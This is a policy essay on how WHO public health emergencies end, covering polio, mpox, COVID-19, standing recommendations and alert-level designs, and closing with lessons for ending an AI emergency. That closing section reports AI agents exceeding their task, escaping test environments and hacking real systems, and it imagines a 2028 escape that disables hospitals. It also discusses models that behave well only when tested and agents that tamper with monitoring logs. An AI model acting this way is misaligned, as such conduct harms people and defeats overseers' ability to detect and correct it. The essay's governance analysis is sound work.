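The goal of eradication makes this reasoning possible, because even a handful of cases is extraordinary when the expected number is zero. Progress does little to end the emergency, because the closer the campaign gets to eradication, the more progress a new outbreak would undo. A committee worried about failing to eradicate polio can therefore find as much reason for concern at 29 cases as at 416.

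Guinea worm, a parasitic disease, is also the target of a global eradication campaign and sometimes crosses borders, but it has never been a PHEIC. It has caused only a dozen or so human cases a year recently. Polio can travel much further and paralyse hundreds of people within months, so there are good reasons to treat it differently. But this means the committee is relying on the danger of polio as well as the eradication goal, and it could reasonably ask how low that danger must be for the emergency to end.

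It is also much harder to prove that polio is gone than to prove that it is under control. Most infections cause no symptoms, so the virus can circulate without paralysing anyone. Karachi had no wild polio cases in 2025, but its sewage kept testing positive for the virus. Worldwide that year, laboratories found wild virus in 673 environmental samples, about 13 for every known case. Proving that the virus is gone requires good surveillance in the places where it is hardest to do, and the funding shortfall threatens that too.

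Some countries do end their outbreaks. In August 2026, WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (2026) announced that five had done so. But other countries keep becoming infected, and no rule says how low the number of infected countries must fall before the emergency can end.

A Director-General could lawfully choose a different baseline. After twelve years, dozens of wild cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan and a few hundred vaccine-derived cases elsewhere are roughly what anyone would expect. By that baseline, polio is a serious long-term problem, as Zika was in late 2016, and the emergency should end. The committee's baseline is also defensible, but the committee should explain why it prefers that one.

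If the committee does wait for zero detections, the emergency will last for years more. Suppose countries meet the target for type 2 and the last detection comes at the end of 2028. Under the committee's usual criteria, the last infected country would stop being classed as infected around the end of January 2030 and would leave the watch list a year later. By then, the emergency would have lasted more than sixteen and a half years.

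## What replaces an emergency once it ends, and could the change be more gradual?

After a PHEIC ends, the IHR let the Director-General keep advising governments, either by continuing temporary recommendations for a while or by issuing standing recommendations if the risk is going to last. For example, WHO could still advise countries to vaccinate travellers if the polio emergency ended.

### Two kinds of advice

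Temporary recommendations are quicker, because the Emergency Committee can discuss them at the meeting where it advises ending the emergency. But each set lasts three months at most, and after a PHEIC they may serve only to prevent or promptly detect a recurrence. Chan and Tedros kept or issued them after at least four of the seven endings: Zika, Kivu Ebola, COVID-19 and the first mpox emergency. The COVID-19 and mpox recommendations ran for three more months after those emergencies ended in May 2023 (Nannini and Burci, 2024, *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*).

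Standing recommendations take more steps to issue. Under Article 53, the Director-General must consider them necessary and appropriate for a specific risk, and must then consult a Review Committee, which is separate from the Emergency Committee. Governments may send the Review Committee information and, through the Director-General, propose recommendations of their own. The Director-General decides and submits the result to the next World Health Assembly "for its consideration" rather than for approval. Article 16 sets no limit on how long standing recommendations can last.

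Standing recommendations can include the same measures as temporary ones, so they could support vaccination certificates for travellers without a PHEIC, and the two-Assembly limit would not apply to them. This weakens one argument for keeping the polio emergency open.

### The first standing recommendations

No Director-General had issued standing recommendations under the current IHR before August 2023. On 27 July Tedros convened two Review Committees, one for COVID-19 and one for mpox. Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health chaired the 20-member COVID-19 committee. WHO reprinted that committee's report in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

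In 2015, standing recommendations seemed too slow for polio because WHO had to consult a Review Committee first. That objection is now hard to sustain, since the COVID-19 Review Committee finished in eight days. It worked from a draft by WHO's staff and had to hurry because the temporary recommendations expired on 4 August. Helen Rees, who chairs the polio committee, was a member.

A majority of the committee's members thought standing recommendations were worth having. Others worried that the recommendations would distract governments from more pressing diseases as COVID-19 declined, or thought ordinary technical advice might work better. In the end the committee agreed only that standing recommendations "may prove useful".

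Members also disagreed about what the IHR allow such recommendations to cover. Some thought they should cover only measures that directly reduce international spread, which would exclude clinical care and fair access to medicines. The committee left those two subjects to Tedros's discretion, and he included both.

The committee's text contained 22 actions under seven headings. Countries were to include COVID-19 in their ordinary infectious disease plans, continue surveillance, and report deaths, hospital admissions and genetic sequences. They were also to keep vaccinating people at high risk, support research and lift any remaining travel restrictions. The mpox recommendations were similar but put more emphasis on linking mpox care to HIV and sexual health services.

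The COVID-19 dates below come from WHO's *Standing Recommendations for COVID-19* and its *Extension of the standing recommendations for COVID-19* (2025). The latest mpox date comes from WHO's *Extension of the Standing Recommendations for Mpox* (2025).

| | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ended | 5 May 2023 | 11 May 2023 |
| Standing recommendations issued | 9 August 2023 | 21 August 2023 |
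| Original expiry date | 30 April 2025 | 20 August 2024 |
| First extension | To 30 April 2026 | To 20 August 2025 |
| Second extension | None known | To 20 August 2026 |

There was a gap of a few days between the temporary and standing recommendations for COVID-19, but the two overlapped for mpox. Tedros declared the second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024 and extended the standing recommendations days later, citing the new emergency as one of the reasons in a WHO letter. Governments therefore had both kinds of recommendations on mpox for about a year.

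The extensions received little outside scrutiny. They appear to rest on the Review Committees' advice of 2023. The Assembly was due to receive the last mpox extension only for information, in May 2026, nine months after it began and three months before it ran out. During a PHEIC, by contrast, the Director-General must consult the experts again about every three months to renew the advice. It is unclear whether Tedros has renewed either set of recommendations since the dates in the table.

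### Did governments follow the advice?

There is little evidence on how well standing recommendations work, and the evidence on surveillance is discouraging. While the temporary recommendations for COVID-19 were still in force, WHO's staff told the Review Committee that many countries were defunding their monitoring despite repeated advice to maintain it. In August 2023, just after Tedros issued the standing recommendations, only 25% of countries still reported COVID-19 deaths to WHO and 11% reported hospital admissions, according to Medical Brief's *WHO issues new advisory for global Covid response plans*. Those figures are too early to show that the standing recommendations failed, but reporting of admissions was still patchy the following winter.

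Mpox reporting has also become less detailed. According to PAHO's *Mpox Multi-Country Outbreak* (2026), the United States moved from weekly to monthly figures and in February 2026 stopped distinguishing clade Ib from clade Ia. The lost detail matters more now that the virus may be spreading locally. In July 2026 the United States and Canada each reported a clade I case in someone who had not travelled and had no known contact with another patient.

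Governments have done what WHO asked on travel. In August 2026, PAHO found no travel measures against mpox in any of the 35 countries it monitors in the Americas. Complying was easy, though, because mpox was already present in much of the region and few governments would have wanted to restrict travel over it.

Vaccine purchases suggest that a PHEIC gets more attention than standing recommendations. Fourteen countries in the Americas bought 106,400 doses through PAHO's shared purchasing fund in 2022 and 2023. The next purchase PAHO reports, of 47,600 doses, came in September 2024, the month after Tedros declared the second emergency. By then, the standing recommendations had been in force for a year. But the new strain gave governments a reason to buy vaccine even without a declaration, so the declaration may not fully explain the purchase.

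Some arrangements made during an emergency can also outlast it. In August 2026 Gavi, WHO and their partners launched a permanent stockpile of mpox vaccine that any country can draw on. It grew out of a dose-sharing arrangement that began during the second emergency, according to WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026). The stockpile is probably more useful to a country facing an outbreak than another year of recommendations.

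### The complaint that an emergency is either on or off

Critics have long objected that a PHEIC is all-or-nothing. On 23 January 2020, the COVID-19 committee, which was almost equally divided, complained that it could only answer yes or no and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

In 2015, a panel led by Barbara Stocking reviewed WHO's response to Ebola in West Africa and suggested an intermediate level of alert that would engage other countries earlier. The following year, a Review Committee chaired by Didier Houssin proposed calling it an "International Public Health Alert". WHO never introduced it, so Houssin had no intermediate level to recommend during his three years as chair of the COVID-19 Emergency Committee.

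After COVID-19, another Review Committee, chaired by Lothar Wieler of Germany's Robert Koch Institute, was more cautious. In 2021 it suggested that WHO issue a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that needed urgent action but were not PHEICs. WHO could have done this under the existing rules, and the committee preferred it to a formal middle level.

In January 2022 the United States proposed adding an "intermediate public health alert" to the IHR and letting WHO's regional directors declare regional emergencies. Negotiators were still discussing an "early action alert" in the spring of 2024. The amendments the Assembly adopted that June contain none of these.

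All these proposals were meant to raise the alarm sooner. Hardly anyone seems to have suggested using a middle level to end an emergency gradually, although it could serve both purposes.

### Objections to a middle level

One objection is that a middle level would create a second threshold to argue about. Committees have struggled to apply three conditions consistently. With two levels, they would have to decide which level's conditions an event met, and decide again as the event changed.

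A middle level could also become the easy choice. The divided committee of January 2020 would very likely have used one, giving the world a formal warning a week earlier. But members might then have felt less pressure to advise a full declaration on 30 January, and nobody can know which effect would have been larger.

Governments that expect to report outbreaks have another reason for doubt. Countries that respond to a PHEIC with travel bans may respond to a lower alert in the same way, and lower alerts would be more common. A government might then hesitate to report an unusual cluster of illness.

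WHO can also do much of this already. It publishes outbreak notices and risk ratings without declaring an emergency, and it helped coordinate the response to the 2026 cruise ship hantavirus outbreak without a PHEIC.

A PHEIC is less binary than it looks, because WHO can vary its advice by country. In May 2026 it gave separate Ebola advice to countries with the virus, countries bordering them, and all other countries. It told only countries with the virus to screen departing travellers at every airport, port and land crossing. It rated the risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the rest of the region, and low elsewhere. WHO also grades emergencies internally to decide how much support to provide, and these grades do not depend on a PHEIC. Mpox was still a "graded emergency" in mid-2026, according to WHO's *Multi-country outbreak of mpox, External situation report 67* (2026), long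 after both mpox PHEICs had ended.

### Why the new level went on top

Governments did much of the negotiating in private, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. One possible reason is that they were also negotiating a separate pandemic agreement. The IHR had never defined a pandemic, and it was useful to have a legal definition of the kind of event the agreement was meant for.

COVID-19 showed why a higher level of alert might matter. Tedros declared the PHEIC on 30 January 2020, but many governments acted only around 11 March, when he described the outbreak as a pandemic. That description had no legal effect. A higher level lets WHO give legal effect to the word "pandemic", which people had responded to. It also avoids the objection about travel bans, because it applies only when a disease has already spread widely or probably will.

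So far WHO has only ruled out the new level, the pandemic emergency. The polio committee found in October 2025 that polio was not a pandemic emergency. Tedros reached the same conclusion about Ebola in May 2026, when he called the level "the new and highest classification", and again in August, according to WHO. The announcement of his November decision to continue the Ebola emergency mentioned only the PHEIC.

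The new top level may still be useful, because a Director-General can now declare a PHEIC and make clear in the same statement that it is not another COVID-19. This has turned the ordinary PHEIC into something like the middle level that reformers wanted. But the new level didn't prevent the travel bans of May 2026, and it doesn't help wind down most emergencies, because they never reach the top level and so can't step down from it.

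### Numerical thresholds

WHO could also make endings more predictable by publishing a numerical threshold in advance. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, called for clear, objective and published criteria for declaring a PHEIC. Similar criteria could apply to ending one.

Thresholds already work for Ebola outbreaks, which are declared over after 42 days without a new case. This well-known rule prevented a premature declaration in April 2020, when a new case appeared in Beni shortly before the countdown was due to finish. But it works because Ebola cases can fall to zero and the disease has a known incubation period. A threshold based on weekly COVID-19 deaths could have ended that emergency just before the wave in China.

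The open-ended polio emergency is the error that a threshold could best have prevented. If WHO had promised in 2014 to end it after two years without a wild polio case outside Afghanistan and Pakistan, the wild-virus part of the emergency would have ended in 2018, because Nigeria had its last wild case in 2016. The vaccine-derived strains would have needed a separate test. In 2021, wild virus paralysed the girl in Malawi, and Tedros would have had to consider a new declaration. That would have been awkward, but the emergency actually in force did not keep the virus out of Malawi.

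A threshold is also only as reliable as the data behind it. In May 2023, a rule based on confirmed mpox cases would have supported ending the emergency, even though many African patients were never tested. Publishing a threshold would have made the decision look more objective without making it better informed, and governments that wanted an emergency to end would have had a reason to test less.

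### Graded steps down

The strongest case for a lower level comes from the 15 months between the two mpox emergencies. If Tedros had moved mpox to a lower level in May 2023 and kept the experts meeting, the second declaration might have come months earlier. A lower level might also have reassured critics of the 2016 decision to end the Zika emergency, who feared that politicians would hear only that the emergency was over.

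An intermediate alert level would also have given the COVID-19 committee a third option. Members could have advised stepping down to it in October 2022, then stepping back up in January 2023 if the wave in China had alarmed them.

But the mpox experience also suggests that a new label alone may achieve little. Standing recommendations were in force for about 12 of those 15 months, and they brought Africa few vaccines and little money. To do more, a lower level would have to include something that standing recommendations lack, such as regular expert meetings or WHO's duty to help countries obtain vaccines, which now applies only during a PHEIC.

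The new risk is that nobody would ever end the lower alert level, because it would be easier to maintain than a full emergency and leaving a disease there would always look prudent. Polio, for example, could easily spend another decade at that level.

### An expiry date

A PHEIC could instead end automatically, say after a year, unless the Director-General renewed it. Five of the nine emergencies lasted longer than a year, so the Director-General would have had to decide whether to renew H1N1, polio, West African Ebola, COVID-19 and the second mpox emergency.

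For most of these emergencies, an expiry date would have changed little because the case for renewal was easy to make. Polio is different because the committee's recent statements do not explain why the situation is still extraordinary. An expiry date would help if renewal required a new finding, with published reasons, on each of the three conditions, though Tedros might still have renewed the polio emergency every year.

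Expiry dates have a mixed record. The US public health emergency for H1N1 expired before WHO's ended, but US health secretaries renewed the one for COVID-19 about a dozen times. The two-Assembly limit on temporary recommendations has worked less well, since the Assembly endorsed exceeding it for both polio and COVID-19.

An expiry date could also end an emergency by accident. In early 2026, Tedros issued a polio renewal after its deadline. If the emergency itself had depended on that renewal, it would have ended when the deadline passed. Giving the decision to the Assembly would make such an accident less likely but would let governments bargain over the decision.

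Of the three designs, an expiry date with published reasons looks best for a long emergency like polio, provided that a short grace period allows for late paperwork. It would not have helped with mpox in 2023, when the problem was what happened after the emergency ended, and regular expert meetings after that point would have helped more.

WHO could try some of these changes without amending the IHR. The Director-General could publish thresholds as a guide to what counts as "extraordinary", or arrange for experts to keep meeting after a PHEIC ends. An automatic expiry date would need an amendment, because under Article 12(5) an emergency ends only when the event no longer meets the definition.

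## What can an AI emergency regime learn from how health emergencies end?

An AI emergency could mean a period in which a government, an international body or a few companies restrict or centralise AI development because of an acute danger. They might forbid the largest training runs (the long computations that produce new models) or move the most advanced work into one supervised project. No international body can declare such an emergency today, but several authors have proposed emergency systems that borrow from WHO. In 2026, a company and a government institute paused some of their own AI work for safety reasons.

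### Proposals that borrow from WHO

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, borrows most directly from the health emergency system. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. They want governments to be able to respond together to a potentially catastrophic risk by suspending hazardous research, halting the deployment of models and freezing flows of money. They cite the IHR Emergency Committee as the relevant precedent.

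The Emergency Committee is an odd model for a body that could halt AI research, because it only advises the Director-General, whose recommendations are not binding. Such a body would be far more powerful than WHO. The proposal also includes no condition for lifting the emergency measures.

The opinion article *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* cites the IHR alongside treaties on nuclear accidents and cybercrime. It recommends triggers agreed in advance, named coordinators and fast communication, which all help to start a response. The similarly titled *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* is more relevant to ending one, because it argues that emergency powers over digital systems must be lawful, proportionate and subject to review. But review alone may not be enough, since the polio emergency is still open after 46 meetings of its committee.

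*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the IHR and the decision chart in Annex 2. That chart is not used to end a PHEIC, so an AI regime built on it would need a separate rule for ending emergencies.

WHO is one of many models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists civil aviation, climate science, particle physics, financial standards and arms control among the fields that authors have drawn on. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies quickly notify their government of an incident and that the government coordinate containment, as in other security-critical industries. *Taking control* (2023) called for a national cap on computing power and a "kill switch" that would let a government quickly tell a company to stop a training run or withdraw access to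 a model, followed by a global moratorium.

These authors understandably concentrate on how to begin an emergency. Nobody has yet had to end an AI emergency, and WHO's member states did not agree on a test for ending theirs until 2024. But the delay was less serious for them, because WHO cannot compel anyone.

### How the pauses of 2026 are meant to end

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already started a small pause and mostly ended it. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. By 1 October it had made all three and could resume most of its testing,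 according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

This ending was better than most PHEICs' in one respect, because the institute published its conditions in advance and made them far more concrete than the five aims the COVID-19 committee listed in October 2022. But meeting the conditions showed only that the institute had installed new controls, not that agents would stop misbehaving. The institute also judged for itself whether it had met the conditions it set. That is probably acceptable when a public body pauses its own tests for a couple of months, but less so when a company stands to make money by resuming.

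Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced two pauses at the company on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The first delays pretraining, the longest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the passage. The delay is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect the model from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

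The end of the second pause depends on a condition instead of a date. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

The two pauses are more alike than they look, because Amodei said that the training delay could be extended "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A decision-maker who can move the end date has to decide by then whether to continue the pause, but doesn't have to end it. The three-month limit on WHO's temporary recommendations works in much the same way.

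Anthropic itself decides when each pause can end, and it has commercial reasons to end one early. Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of most leads. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, "employee-like access", so they may be able to tell whether it has met its own standard.

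Amodei would also like governments to have this power. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. The law would also have to specify who decides when a pause is over and what test they use.

The British government is seeking an international agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The announcement includes no emergency status or end point. Principles that are meant to be permanent don't need an end point, but the first guardrail includes being able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, and a government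 that does so will eventually have to decide when to end the intervention.

### A limit on training runs, and three ways to end it

Suppose that in March 2028 an AI system escapes from its developer's test network, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and disables hospital computers for a week. The governments of the countries with the most advanced AI companies agree to forbid any training run larger than the largest completed so far. Inspectors check the big data centres. By 1 April, engineers have deleted every copy they can find. A council of the governments, advised by experts, will decide when the limit ends.

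The escape is partly real. Johnson recalled that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems.

The council could borrow any of three tests from the health record:

| Health precedent | Rule for the training limit | Likely end |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola: a fixed period without cases | Twelve months without a serious incident | 1 April 2029 at the earliest |
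| COVID-19: definition no longer met | The danger is no longer extraordinary, or developers can control it | When the council is persuaded, perhaps after two or three years |
| Polio: elimination | Nobody can build or run a system that could do this | Probably never |

### Twelve months without an incident

The 42-day countdown for Ebola works because the disease has a known incubation period. AI incidents have no equivalent period. A forgotten copy of the escaped system could sit unused on a server for years, so the council's twelve-month period would be a guess.

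A year without a serious incident is also weaker evidence than it seems. If such incidents happened at random about once every two years, there would be a 61% chance, roughly, of seeing none in a given year. The council would need about 30 years without one to be 95% confident that they happen less than once every ten years on average.

Even that calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, and the limit itself changes them. While nobody may train a larger model, no larger model can cause an incident, so the council would learn only about the models that already existed. Lifting the limit would then permit larger models that might be more dangerous, whereas ending an Ebola emergency does not make the virus more dangerous.

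The council would also have to decide which incidents restart the countdown. The World Internet Conference reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, so the countdown would never finish if any incident could restart it. But if only another disaster could, the council would ignore smaller failures that might have warned of one.

Companies that wanted to resume training would also have a reason to call an incident minor or keep quiet about it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers encourages openness through the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reduce the fear of blame, but it would not help much if every report delayed the whole industry by another year.

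A quiet period would be more useful after a partial lifting. The council could allow one larger training run under inspection, watch the resulting model for some months, and only then allow more. The wait would produce evidence about the kind of model the council was worried about.

### A danger that no longer meets the definition

Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency largely because the disease was no longer unusual or unexpected. An AI limit with the same wording could end for a bad reason. Suppose a dozen smaller escapes happen by mid-2029 and newspapers stop putting them on the front page. The council could truthfully find that escapes were no longer extraordinary and lift the limit, even though nothing had become safer.

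As people got used to COVID-19, they also became immune to its worst effects, and deaths fell. But people can get used to AI incidents without gaining any protection from them.

A definition based only on what models can do would fail in the opposite way, because the limit would never end. The next generation of models will be at least as capable whenever companies are allowed to train it.

A better definition of the danger would compare capability with safeguards. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The limit could then end for one developer at a time, much as WHO's polio recommendations treat each country separately. Developers would also have a reason to improve their safeguards, since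 doing so would end the limit for them.

It is hard to know whether safeguards will work on a model that nobody has trained yet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has said there is no reliable proof that current methods will work for more powerful systems. A strict council could wait many years for such proof, while one under commercial pressure could accept a list of installed controls and lift the limit within months. Both could claim to be applying the same definition, so the council would need to publish in advance what evidence it would accept.

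### Elimination

Vaccination can make poliovirus die out because the virus survives only by passing from person to person, but the knowledge of how to train an AI system persists. Developers also cannot recall copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once they have published them.

The council could set the narrower goal of destroying every copy of the escaped system. Success might be possible but would be hard to prove. Laboratories can look for silent polio infections in sewage, but a copy on a disconnected disk leaves nothing to sample.

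If the council insisted on the wider goal, it would probably have to widen the limit over time. Training methods improve, so a smaller run can later produce an equally capable model. To maintain the same level of protection, the council would have to lower the permitted size and inspect more data centres. The polio emergency also widened in 2015, when Chan extended it to vaccine-derived strains and made it much harder to end.

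Someone who believes that one more failure could kill everyone might accept a limit that never ends. For a less extreme danger, the definition test seems the most workable of the three, because the council and the companies can meet it by making AI safer. The countdown only requires them to wait, and elimination requires something they probably cannot achieve.

### Who holds power while the limit lasts?

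Even after twelve years, the main burden of the polio emergency is that some travellers need a vaccination certificate. WHO does not send inspectors or impose bans under a PHEIC, so one that lasts too long does not prolong any coercive power.

National law complicates this a little. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024) studied whether governments had written terms such as PHEIC into their emergency legislation. If a national law ties special powers to a PHEIC, keeping the PHEIC in place too long could prolong those powers, though the government can change the law.

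An international limit on AI training would need coercive power from the start. Somebody would have to inspect data centres, track the supply of advanced chips and punish violations. If governments also centralised development, by letting one supervised project continue while everyone else stopped, the people running the emergency might control the most capable AI in the world until the emergency ended. That control would give them a far stronger motive to prolong the emergency than WHO has in a health emergency, which keeps money and staff coming in.

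Emergencies that grant real powers can last for decades. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, as a basis for sanctions, and his successors were still renewing it more than 40 years later. Under American law, such emergencies lapse unless the president renews them each year. This has been a weak safeguard because the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew them.

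An international limit would also protect the lead of the countries and companies that were ahead when it began, since they would keep their models and the rest could not overtake them. The World Internet Conference already worries that a few countries monopolise computing power and decisions about AI. It cites a United Nations count in which seven of the 193 member states took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives and 118 took part in none. Under the IHR, a state where the health emergency has occurred can propose ending it. An AI regime would have to decide whether to give the same right to a country that has no advanced AI company but much to gain from the technology.

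Some of the harm would come from delayed benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Even if he is much too optimistic, a long limit could cause deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died because of it. A Director-General who keeps a health emergency open too long also benefits from having no identifiable victims, but the stakes are usually much lower.

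### Why AI risk is harder to measure than a disease

An AI model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and badly elsewhere, so a good result is weaker evidence than it would be for a model that could not. Sewage tests for poliovirus do not have this problem, because the virus does not change when a laboratory looks for it. A council that relied on AI test results to lift a limit would have to allow for this weakness in the evidence.

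The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release model tests, that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. The institute also wrote that "Alignment is not solved".

The council could instead rely on how systems behave in ordinary use, which has worked fairly well so far. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in models' written reasoning. In one case at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

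Rein, who works at METR, warns that later systems may be better at concealment. He argues that developers should treat the tools that record and display an agent's actions as critical to security, because an agent might tamper with them. If agents could do so, a year without reported incidents might mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding its failures. Health committees have also had to rely on poor data, as they did for mpox in Africa in 2023. More testing could in principle have fixed that, but it helps less with an AI system that can recognise the tests.

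New virus variants are the closest parallel in past health emergencies to new AI models. The COVID-19 committee accepted the risk of a worse variant, and none has appeared so far. A good record could not reassure an AI council in the same way, because companies design each new model to be more capable than the last. But governments have more control over new models than over new variants, because they can decide when to allow the next training run and can test the result before allowing another.

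An AI council might need to be more careful than WHO about ending an emergency early, because a mistake could be much harder to correct. After the first mpox emergency ended, Tedros could declare another as soon as he judged it necessary. Governments could also bring back a limit on training, but they could not recover a dangerous model that someone had already stolen or published.

### Ending too early or never ending

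People who fear an early end think that the current pauses are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland adds that the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown by one country alone would probably not be enough. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

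Amodei also wants a slower pace, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn how to control AI systems more capable than people. Lifland does not expect a reliable answer within a year or two, even with AI helping with the research. If that is right, the danger would still be growing when a limit ended after twelve months without an incident. If Amodei is right that careful work can keep the risks small, a limit lasting many years would delay medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety, and would leave a few governments with extraordinary powers throughout.

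The AI Futures Project's plan would also end the pause if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race ahead regardless. The group would then resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, even though AI would be as dangerous as before. No Director-General has had to end an emergency because another country was deliberately spreading the disease, so past health emergencies offer little guidance on this.

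WHO's advice on COVID-19 outlasted the emergency, and an AI regime could likewise keep precautions in place after an emergency ends. The extraordinary powers, such as a monopoly for one supervised project or inspections without a warrant, could lapse after a year unless legislatures that did not hold those powers voted to renew them. The limit on training could continue under ordinary law, with published conditions that a developer could meet and a right to challenge the decision in court.

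This would ease some of the fear of permanent control without anyone having to declare AI safe. But legislatures are slow and companies would lobby them, so the ordinary law might come late or be too weak. Several governments would also have to pass similar laws at about the same time.
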